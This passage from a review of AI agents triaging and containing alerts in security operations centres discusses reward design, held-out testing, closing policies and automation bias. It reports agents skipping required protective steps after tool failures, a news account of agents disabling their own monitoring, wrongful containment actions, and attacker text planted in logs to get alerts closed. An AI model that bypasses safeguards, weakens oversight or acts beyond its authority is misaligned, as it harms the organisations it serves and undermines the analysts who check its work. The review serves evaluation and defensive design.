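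Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a simpler case in *GDPO*, where rewards of 0 and 1 for a group of two answers produce the same scores as rewards of 0 and 2. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the difference, but when they tried this on a tool-use task, the model failed to learn the required answer format. Their method scores each kind of reward separately and then applies the weights. A SOC could perhaps treat "did not close an attack" as a separate reward with a heavy weight, although Liu and colleagues did not test their method on security alerts.

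The division also makes the 0.4 threshold only a rough guide. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division, and they calculate that restoring it would move the break-even point by an amount that depends on group size and the mix of cases.

If all eight answers to an alert earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that alert. In Canale's six runs, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers had differing rewards. Each run therefore depended on a small number of alerts, which may explain why the results varied so much.

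A penalty that does affect training can be too strong. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the average payoff for "buggy" at three times that of "correct", their two code models caught more bugs but also called more correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. A triage model that changed in the same way would miss few attacks but send analysts a large share of the false alarms.

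### Searches prompted by an irrelevant cue

An agent also learns from its rewards which tool to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need a Python program. In some runs they added a meaningless label, such as one that looked like a web-index reference, to every factual question. Then they put the same label on mathematics problems.

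On school-level problems, the model ran a web search 0.9% of the time without the label and 40.1% of the time with it. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% without the label to 83.0% with it, because the model could ignore a useless search and still solve the problem. A test that graded only final answers would have missed the habit. When the cue was instead an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

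The shortcut formed only under certain conditions:

- The model had to be learning the task. It improved steadily on factual questions but made little progress in mathematics, and labels that suggested programming, when attached to the mathematics problems, did not create a similar habit of running Python.
- The label had to suggest the tool. Programming labels attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.
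- The link had to be strong. In a test of the formatting instruction, the habit was clear when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue were search questions, and it had nearly vanished at 70%.

These results come from artificial data and a single training run per condition, so the 80% figure is unlikely to carry over exactly. But security alerts contain many labels that could act as cues, such as product names, customer names and the titles of detection rules. If nearly all the training alerts labelled "payroll" were about fraudulent emails, an agent handling Dana's alert might search her mail and never check when the phone that gave the approval was added to her account.

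Yang and colleagues cut needless searches to almost zero, with no loss of accuracy, by having a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting 0.5 from the reward for each one that was not. A SOC should be careful about copying this, because the deduction applies to unnecessary searches but not to missing ones. An agent that learns to search less may close alerts on even less evidence. A judge for triage would also have to penalize closing an alert without a necessary search.

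### Finding the problem before deployment

In Canale's first experiment, wrongful closures fell from 26.9% to 15.6%, and a SOC that had run only that experiment would have deployed the reinforcement-trained model. The model's weakness appeared only on types of attack that had been kept out of training and tuning. Holding out individual alerts is not enough, because the model will have seen others of the same type.

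Results need to be reported for each type of alert. In Canale's test, emergency access supplied two-thirds of the held-out alerts, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of performance on the other three types. The test should also include harmless routine work the model has not seen, such as the launch of a new service. MalConv's shortcut was discovered only because Canale had held back a whole toolchain of harmless files.

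Conventional tools need to be tested on attack types they weren't tuned for as much as models do. The simulated company's detection rules were tuned on sixteen attack types and found 85% of those attacks, but they found only 22% of attacks from the ten other types.

Testing a model on held-out types can show that it generalises badly, but not which cue misled it. To identify the cue, a SOC can use the method from *Spurious Tool Use* and run the same alert with and without a suspected label, checking whether the searches or the verdict change. *Lightweight Yet Secure* also recommends reading the model's answers at intervals during training, which can reveal failures that the score misses, such as empty scripts.

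One training run is also not enough to judge whether the larger penalty works. Canale's first three reinforcement runs used the same reward and starting model, and differed only in the order of the alerts and the random choice of answers. They closed 57%, 68% and 86% of the held-out attack alerts. The larger penalty would have looked like a success if it had been tried only on run 2, and useless if tried only on run 3.

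The supervised results have the same weakness, because Canale trained the one-epoch and two-epoch models only once each for this comparison. The drop from 36% to 13% is promising but has not been repeated. Canale advises using separate validation data to choose the number of epochs instead of assuming that two is right.

Closing an alert that contains attack events loses the attack only if no other alert for it is still open, so an evaluation needs to count lost attacks as well as closed alerts. In Canale's complete pipeline, which limits what the model may close, Gemini 4 closed 109 such alerts and lost no attacks. A version of the reinforcement-trained model that had seen all the attack types closed almost the same number, 118, but lost four attacks. The supervised model it started from closed 271 and lost 15. The held-out results count only alerts, so they don't show how many attacks would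 have disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue.

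## Deciding what an agent may close or change on its own

The more an agent is allowed to do on its own, the more harm a wrong verdict does. If it can only write a report on Dana's alert, it may mislead an analyst, who still has a chance to notice the mistake. If it can close the alert, probably nobody will look at it again. If it can disable accounts, a mistake may delay payroll.

### Four levels of authority

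*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) divides SOC work into five levels, from analysts handling every alert by hand to agents running the SOC with minimal oversight. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels, and at the third, failures "become actions rather than advice". Both scales rank agents by how closely people supervise them, so one level can include both closing an alert about a printer and shutting down a payroll server. Sorting by what the agent may do makes the cost of its mistakes easier to see:

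| The agent may | If it mistakes harmless activity for an attack | If it mistakes an attack for harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An analyst spends a few minutes finding out that Dana is on holiday | The analyst reads a reassuring report and may agree with it |
| Close low-risk alerts | It escalates the alert, which costs the same few minutes | Nobody looks again, and the intruder keeps all three accounts |
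| Take reversible containment, such as ending a session | Dana has to sign in again | The session continues until an analyst reaches the alert |
| Take disruptive containment, such as disabling accounts or isolating a server | The payroll runs late, or a service goes down | The attack continues, and a team that relies on the agent may have nobody on call |

A SOC can grant these permissions separately. The last two rows apply to an agent that is allowed to contain attacks but not to close alerts, so an analyst eventually sees whatever the agent missed.

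The usual safeguard is to require a person's approval for disruptive actions, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) warns that disengaged users may approve actions less carefully.

A rough calculation shows how different the thresholds should be. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is an attack. Closing it is worthwhile only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of a review:

*p × cost of a missed attack < cost of a review*

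Containing it at once is worthwhile if the damage prevented outweighs the damage done by mistake, which works out as:

*p > cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + damage from waiting)*

Suppose a review costs $10, a missed attack $100,000, and waiting until the analysts arrive at 08:00 lets a real attacker do $10,000 of damage. All the figures here are invented:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Worthwhile when the chance of an attack is |
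|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | $100,000 | below 0.01% |
| End the session | $10 | above 0.1% |
| Disable an account on payday | $2,500 | above 20% |
| Isolate the payroll server | $40,000 | above 80% |

With these numbers, an agent could end sessions on fairly weak evidence but would need very strong evidence to close anything. The table assumes that each action stops the attack, but ending Dana's session might not, because the intruder still has the password and an approved phone.

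### AIDA: a proposal, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after watching their five agent designs close alerts on empty results and spoil correct verdicts by reviewing themselves. It splits the work among four components:

1. The *Strategist*, a language model, decides what evidence the case needs and requests up to five searches.
2. The *Executor*, ordinary software with no language model, runs each search. It records whether the search returned records, ran correctly but found nothing, or failed.
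3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used all five searches, it must propose a verdict from what it has.
4. The *Adversary*, a separate model call, sees the proposal and the evidence but none of the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific missing fact could change it.
5. The *Judge* reads the proposal, the objection and the evidence. It gives the final verdict or orders another round of searches and names what to look for. The third round has to end in a verdict.

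Everything goes into a ledger that the components can add to but never overwrite. A later round can reach a different verdict, but the earlier verdict stays in the ledger, along with any evidence against it.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify stopping. AIDA made an average of 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the five earlier designs made roughly the same number before either decision.

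One test case was a harmless alert about an employee's email login. The Strategist found seven successful logins from one address in three minutes, took them for a script using a stolen account, and proposed escalation with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the ledger showed no failed logins and none from outside the internal network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert, although an intruder with the password and access to the internal network could have left the same records.

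In the main test of 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, while the best of the earlier designs missed 40.4%. It sent 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, to analysts, and only 12 of those were harmless. The share sent to analysts is high only because 18% of the alerts in the test came from attacks. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The challenge and the judging do not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and every time it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. It never rescued an attack, so the Strategist's own proposals must already have missed only those seven. No case in the main test went to a second round either. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on 300 of the alerts with some roles removed (the counts are worked out from the published scores):

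| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system, at less than a fifth of the cost. It probably did so much better than the earlier designs because of its instructions or the way the Executor labels search results, but the experiment does not separate the two.

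The 3.1% also comes from a single scenario, the one in which two detection rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA caught 217 of those 220 but only one of the other five. Tsegai and colleagues had used 170 other alerts from the same scenario to adjust AIDA's instructions, so it may have been better prepared for this attack than for others.

Results were more encouraging in a smaller test on a second scenario, where AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. It missed the twentieth because the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted the closure. Separate reviewers provide limited help when they all rely on the same incomplete search.

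The choice of model also matters. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's scores on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B, used in the same roles, caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

### Closing rules outside the model

In AIDA, a language model still makes the final decision on every alert. Canale's complete pipeline takes most of the dangerous decisions away from the model with a closing policy, which works like this:

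1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. One example is a program trying to break out of its container, the compartment that isolates it from the rest of the machine.
2. Conventional software combines the remaining signals into a risk score for each person, device or service, and passes part of the risk on to whatever is linked to it. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without a model call.
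3. Gemini 4 reads the other alerts. It can close one only if it judges the activity harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Analysts get the rest.

Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods, and then on three fresh ones generated after the design was final:

| | First three periods | Three fresh periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
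| Sent to analysts whatever the model answers | 102 | 105 |
| Left for Gemini 4 to decide | 25 | 23 |
| Lost by Gemini 4 | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day, without and with Gemini 4 | 17.8 and 5.8 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

The model lost none of the first 25 attacks, but with so few cases the true loss rate could be as high as about 14%. In the fresh periods, it lost 4 of 23. Overall, it lost about one in twelve of the attacks it ruled on, but under 2% of all the attacks the pipeline had detected.

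Gemini 4 did much worse in the earlier test without a closing policy, where it lost 12 of 39 detected attacks. The policy accounts for only part of the improvement. When Canale replayed the first three periods without the limits on what it could close, the model lost four more attacks and let through 2.5 fewer false alarms a day.

The risk scores made a bigger difference. In one period, Gemini 4 kept alerts open for 37% of all attacks when it triaged alerts from the older scoring method, and for 67% with the linked scores. The linked scores detected more attacks. They also raised alerts on several of the accounts and machines that each attack touched, so when the model wrongly closed one alert, another usually stayed open. In Dana's case, closing the alert on her account would still leave the alerts on the other two clerks open. But analysts open about four case files per detected attack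 with the linked scores, compared with about two under simpler scoring.

The extra alerts also helped against an attacker who wrote innocent explanations into the logs. Canale's simulated attacker tried this in seven of the attacks left to Gemini 4 and got the targeted alert closed in two of them. In both, another alert, which the attacker could not write to, stayed open.

The risk limit is the more dependable of the two conditions for closing an alert because the model cannot influence it. The confidence limit depends on the model's own output, and Canale's small trained models output a confidence of 0.9 for every alert. Even if that figure were accurate, closing an alert at 0.9 would mean accepting a one-in-ten chance that it is an attack, which is a thousand times the break-even point for closing in the invented example above.

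A closing policy cannot help with an attack that never raises an alert. The pipeline found 14 of 81 attacks (17%) from the ten types that Canale had excluded from the tuning of the detection rules, compared with 88% of attacks from familiar types. Gemini 4 changed neither figure. A SOC that measured only what the model closed would have seen no losses in the first three periods, even though the pipeline missed 67 of the 81 unfamiliar attacks.

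### Agents that contain attacks

An agent with containment tools can find the real attacker and still do damage. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models in 40 simulated incidents each, where they could isolate computers, block web domains and reset user accounts. Every incident started with a phishing email, and the attacker kept advancing for up to 15 steps unless the agent intervened. Some of the evidence contained text planted to provoke wrong actions.

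| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the threat, but they often also acted against innocent targets. Barnes points out that isolating the wrong server takes production down and blocking the wrong domain breaks business services.

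Barnes calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 partially calibrated because it waited longest and had the lowest rate of wrong containment. Much of that lower rate comes from acting less often. Sonnet took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents, although every one was a real attack. When it did act, it made at least one wrong containment in 72% of incidents, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, and the instructions may have encouraged the use of containment tools by listing every one with examples.

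Automatic containment is attractive because it is fast. Canale simulated its effects using a triage model's verdicts on the two-day run from the earlier triage test, without the closing policy. In one version, a person reviewed every alert after a realistic delay. In the other, the system isolated the account or machine at once if the verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and left the rest to people.

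| | Attacks contained | Median time to containment | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic containment and closing | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The automatic version was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. Its median delay before containment, 8.9 minutes, counts only the attacks it contained. Judging by the number of reviews, these appear to be the same alerts as in the triage test, which covered 39 attacks. If so, the automatic version left more than half of those attacks uncontained, and the median delay across all detected attacks has no finite value.

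Most of the missing attacks were presumably lost because the model had closed their alerts. A SOC could avoid such losses by letting the agent isolate machines on a "malicious" verdict and sending everything else to people. Canale did not simulate that combination. It would save fewer reviews than automatic closing, but it should keep much of the speed without losing the attacks that the model misjudges.

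The wrongful isolations would remain. Automation took 16 containment actions a day, and 2 of them were against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. Such an isolation is easy to undo, but it prolongs the outage. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the daily actions to 14 and the wrongful ones to 1.3, which means about one fewer wrongful action over the day and a half that counted.

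Attacks are also far rarer in reality than in the simulation. A company with one attack a month and the same amount of suspicious-looking routine work might see 60 wrongful isolations for each justified one. The simulation probably overstates how well the human reviewers perform as well, because it models their delays but apparently not their mistakes.

Some precautions reduce the damage from a wrong action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that first tests a containment measure on a simplified copy of the network to see whether it would bring down other systems. The agent also attaches an undo script to the incident ticket. These steps guard against outages caused by the measure, but they would not necessarily reveal that the agent had picked the wrong machine.

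Another agent may notice such a mistake and be unable to correct it. In a simulated incident from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agent acting as team lead isolated a network gateway called vpn-gw-1. The agent acting as analyst had records showing that the attack came from vpn-gw-2, told the lead, and asked for that gateway to be contained. The lead answered that it could not authorise a change of target, and the analyst's own final record still named the wrong gateway as the contained machine. The objection had no effect because this team had no equivalent of the judge in AIDA, who has to rule on objections.

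### When a required step fails

A SOC can require an agent to take certain steps first, such as saving a copy of a computer's memory before isolating it. If the tool for that step is unavailable, the agent may look for another way to finish the job. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on twelve ordinary office tasks, each with a required protection. The agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or check access rights before querying a database. In some runs, the researchers made the protective step fail temporarily.

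When failures targeted the protective step, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs. When failures were placed at random, and so hit that step less often, agents dropped it in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a check of the finished work would have found nothing wrong. Agents also skipped the protection in a third of the runs with no failure. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, largely because it had ignored the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs.

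Clearer error messages did not fix the problem. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped the protection about equally often whether the tool reported that the step had failed, was incomplete or had an unknown status. In 68 runs, an agent went ahead even after a verification tool confirmed that the protection was missing. The problem also occurs outside office tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while working on their tasks.

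Ma and colleagues then added a check outside the model that ran when an agent tried to act. The software blocked any change, upload or query unless it had proof of the required protection for that exact file or request. Agents lost the protection 97 times in 288 runs without the check and never in 576 runs with it. A working check should produce this result, but it covers only the actions that someone has connected to it.

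After failures, agents completed more tasks when the software blocked an action and listed the safe alternatives than when it only blocked the action. GPT-4o mini went from completing 9 of 35 tasks to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

The same kind of check would suit an incident investigation, though none of these tasks was one. Suppose the SOC requires that, before closing the alert, an agent look up when the approving phone was added to Dana's account, and the lookup times out. The software would block the agent from closing the alert without a successful result, and could prompt it to try a second source or escalate.

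An agent also needs to check that it still has permission just before it acts. An analyst might approve disabling Dana's account at 08:05 and withdraw the approval at 08:06, after Dana calls from the beach. In scripted tests, Ma and colleagues changed or withdrew the authorisation between planning and action. The version of their software that relied on the original approval went ahead in all 112 cases, while the version that checked again immediately before acting refused in all 112.

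## What human reviewers catch

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person, such as an analyst who reads the agent's report or approves a containment action. The value of these safeguards depends on how often that person notices the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent marks Dana's alert "harmless: correct password, approved by phone", and an analyst checks the verdict at 08:00. The analyst could ask when that phone was added to the account, or agree and open the next alert.

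### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads to two kinds of error, a distinction that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, takes from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, such as disabling Dana's account because the agent mistook a holiday login for an attack. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict partly fits both definitions, since the verdict is advice and also means no warning was given, but the result is a missed attack.

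*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured omission and commission errors separately, using software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. Participants made more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only for simple tasks with interruptions.

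Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks they knew little about. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none.

But expertise protects reviewers only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

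### The phishing triage trial

The most direct evidence about security analysts comes from Bono, who works at Microsoft and tested the company's own Phishing Triage Agent. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each judged a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, with a folder of screenshots, links and attachments for each email. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and they earned four accuracy points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

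Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The *control* group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The *Aware* group (56) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first. They also saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and knew how accurate it was.
- The *Blind* group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

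The emails came from a set of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created artificial mistakes to see how analysts would handle them. Bono labeled malicious emails as harmless and attached explanations taken from similar harmless emails. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

Each queue had five malicious emails, four with the right verdict and one that the agent had supposedly labelled harmless. It also had 20 harmless emails, 19 with the right verdict and one labelled malicious. The agent was therefore right in 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones, and Bono gave the Aware group those figures.

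Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their verdicts were also more accurate, with a 77% higher F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails found with the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right.

Both figures apply when analysts review only the emails the agent calls malicious and the agent makes no mistakes. Bono says 80% accuracy is closer to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. At that level, the gains fall to 5.0 times and 48%. If 20% of the emails are malicious, instead of the 11.8% in the original set, the first gain falls further, to 3.1 times.

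Most of the extra speed came from skipping emails. In the 6.5-fold case, 83% of the gain came from not reading those that the agent called harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. The Aware group also spent more time on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper prints these times as seconds, but an analyst could hardly open a folder of evidence in two seconds.)

### When the agent wrongly said "harmless"

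The analysts in the Aware group judged the whole queue, so Bono could also see what they did with the verdicts that the product would normally hide from them. These are the shares of emails that each group got wrong:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
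| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts missed nearly half of the planted malicious emails when these came with the wrong verdict attached. The planted emails were not harder to recognise, since the control group missed about the same share of them as of the other malicious emails.

The order of the queue may have contributed, because the Aware group always saw the planted email after the first five. The Blind group's results could show how much the order mattered, but Bono gives these error rates only for the other two groups.

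An October article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), states in its subtitle that analysts whom the AI told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those working without it. The figure probably comes from Bono's trial, where the miss rates were 46% and 17%, a ratio of 2.7. The trial supports a narrower claim, about phishing emails with planted verdicts. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the rates come from about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. With so few people, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5.

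Some of the deference was reasonable. The Aware group knew that 5% of harmless verdicts were wrong. Under the scoring rule, calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%, so an analyst who found an email slightly odd did better by agreeing with the agent. A SOC where a missed attack costs far more than a review needs analysts to flag emails at a lower threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias, but the Aware group had the exact error rate and still missed 46% of the planted emails.

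Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The difference between 54% and 48% is not statistically significant, but there were so few planted emails that the data are also compatible with an increase of about 25 percentage points. Analysts did spend extra time on malicious emails, which suggests that they were checking.

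The university SOC shows a similar pattern on live tickets. Banstola and colleagues found seven cases in which the analyst and the Companion reached opposite verdicts, and in all seven the Companion had labelled the ticket malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The published counts imply that analysts lowered 8 of the Companion's 30 malicious verdicts and accepted all 38 of its harmless ones. Those 38 may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently checked them.

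Only one of the seven disagreements was a clear mistake by the Companion. Most of the others were about how much weight to give the outside address's clean reputation when a detection rule had fired. Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' corrections as a sign that they did not trust the tool blindly. That is a fair conclusion for malicious verdicts, but the study provides little evidence on whether the analysts would have noticed a wrong "harmless" verdict.

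Practitioners worry about the same error. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 25 SOC staff rated five risks of language models and scored over-reliance highest overall because it can lead to missed attacks. Most wanted models to err towards false alarms, which makes sense if analysts examine "malicious" verdicts more critically than "harmless" ones.

### Reviewing only the malicious verdicts

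Microsoft's phishing agent resolves the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the rest. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and recommends it, arguing that analysts would mostly agree with those classifications anyway. Microsoft is now extending the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, in preview. But the trial covered only phishing, and analysts have to check quite different evidence for an alert like Dana's.

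Reviewers who check only malicious verdicts can catch an agent's false alarms but not its missed attacks. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 alerts, each for a reported email, and 120 of the emails are malicious. Agent A finds 80% of the malicious emails, as in Bono's less optimistic case, while agent B finds 40%. Both agents' malicious verdicts are right 80% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
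| Malicious emails sent to analysts | 96 | 48 |
| Harmless emails sent to analysts | 24 | 12 |
| Share of reviewed emails that are malicious | 80% | 80% |
| Emails closed without review | 880 | 940 |
| Malicious emails among those closed | 24 | 72 |

Agent B misses three times as many attacks, but to the analysts it looks just as accurate and halves their work. They see only the malicious emails that the agent caught. If the SOC calculated each agent's detection rate from reviewed emails alone, it would get 100% for both. More careful reviewers would not change this, because the missed attacks are among the closed alerts. To find them, someone has to check a sample of those alerts.

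Checking all of them is a different matter. Applying the trial's error rates and times to agent A's queue gives a rough comparison:

| Analysts review | Malicious emails found (of 120) | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's malicious verdicts | 84 | 13 | 5 hours |
| All 1,000, with the agent's verdicts | 97 | 133 | 32 hours |
| All 1,000, without the agent | 99 | 311 | 39 hours |

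Reviewers who check only the emails the agent labels malicious find about six times as many attacks per hour as reviewers working without the agent, but 15 fewer attacks in total. That drop may be due to chance. With an 80%-accurate agent, Bono found no statistically significant difference in the share of malicious emails that reviewers caught.

Bono's argument that reviewing harmless verdicts adds little also depends on how common attacks are. In this queue, analysts find 13 more malicious emails in 27 more hours of work, or about one every two hours, which could be well worth it. If only 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, as in the earlier triage example, agent A would close two of the attacks. Analysts would then spend about 300 hours reading closed alerts to find one.

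Even that may be optimistic, because Bono made the planted mistakes from emails that the agent had correctly identified as malicious. Attacks that an agent actually misses may look more innocent, so people may miss them more often too.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Making the analyst commit to a judgment before the agent's verdict appears can reduce automation bias. This is called a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic agreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that such steps reduce bias more reliably than explanations when people make single decisions. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

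Wrong advice still does some harm after people have decided for themselves:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's answer. Wrong answers lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct answers raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.
- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue samples whether the share of tumour cells was above 25%. They dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The denominator includes assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher.
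- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified aircraft and then saw advice. On easy cases with wrong advice, an estimated 8.3% of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, followed it, compared with 18.2% of the general public.

Everyone in these three experiments decided first, so the results measure how much error remains but not how much deciding first helped. None of the participants was doing security work.

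For a SOC, the main objection to forcing steps is that they burden analysts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter steps have improved decisions but made tools less pleasant to use. An analyst who has to investigate Dana's login from scratch before reading the agent's answer also saves no time.

A compromise is to show the analyst the evidence the agent collected and reveal the agent's verdict only after the analyst has decided. Elastic already keeps verdicts out of its investigating agents' reports to avoid swaying the agent that makes the final decision, and the same separation could help a human reader.

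The results from Bono's control group, which judged emails without AI, are a rough guide to what hiding the verdict might achieve. If analysts judged the 880 emails that agent A called harmless as well as that group judged its emails, they would find 20 of the 24 missed attacks instead of 13. They would also call about 300 harmless emails malicious, compared with 120 when the verdict was visible. The verdict helps analysts on most harmless emails, so a SOC that hides it has to deal with more false alarms.

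### Showing the evidence and what is missing

The analyst at 08:00 might see "harmless, 92% confidence", or might see "The password was correct. A phone approved the login. The agent did not check when that phone joined the account." The second version lets the analyst see which search is missing. Antipov similarly recommends showing the sequence of events, the original records and a list of what the agent could not establish.

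There is a small test of explanations on security analysts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four displays with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students who had a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four per display:

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
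| Written explanation | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with a written explanation on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The best display still included the confidence level, so this is evidence for adding an explanation but not for removing the score. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and describes the findings as preliminary. The results do not separate cases where the AI was wrong from cases where it was right, or missed attacks from false alarms, so they do not show whether a better display would have helped with Bono's planted emails.

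A fluent explanation can also make review worse. Novices in Rajhans's study tended to over-trust the written explanations, and *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. This is consistent with what happened at the university SOC, where analysts started using the Companion after it began attaching screenshots of its lookups. Screenshots are quick to check, but they cover only the searches the agent ran.

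Another option is to show evidence without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested this on 290 online participants. Those who saw only evidence needed about as much proof to reach a conclusion as people without AI, while recommendations changed how much proof people needed. *ContextBuddy* (2025) applies the idea to security alerts by listing the evidence for and against each possible classification. The paper tested this with non-experts and left tests with SOC analysts to future work.

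Another problem with confidence scores is that the level that justifies closing an alert depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate anything with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack, but a score of 30% may look low enough to dismiss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes correcting the scores and showing them with a recommendation based on such a threshold.

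In a simulation, raw scores led to many more missed attacks than the proposed display did. However, no human analysts took part, and the simulated analyst with raw scores escalated only at scores of 70% or above, so the extra missed attacks follow largely from that assumption.

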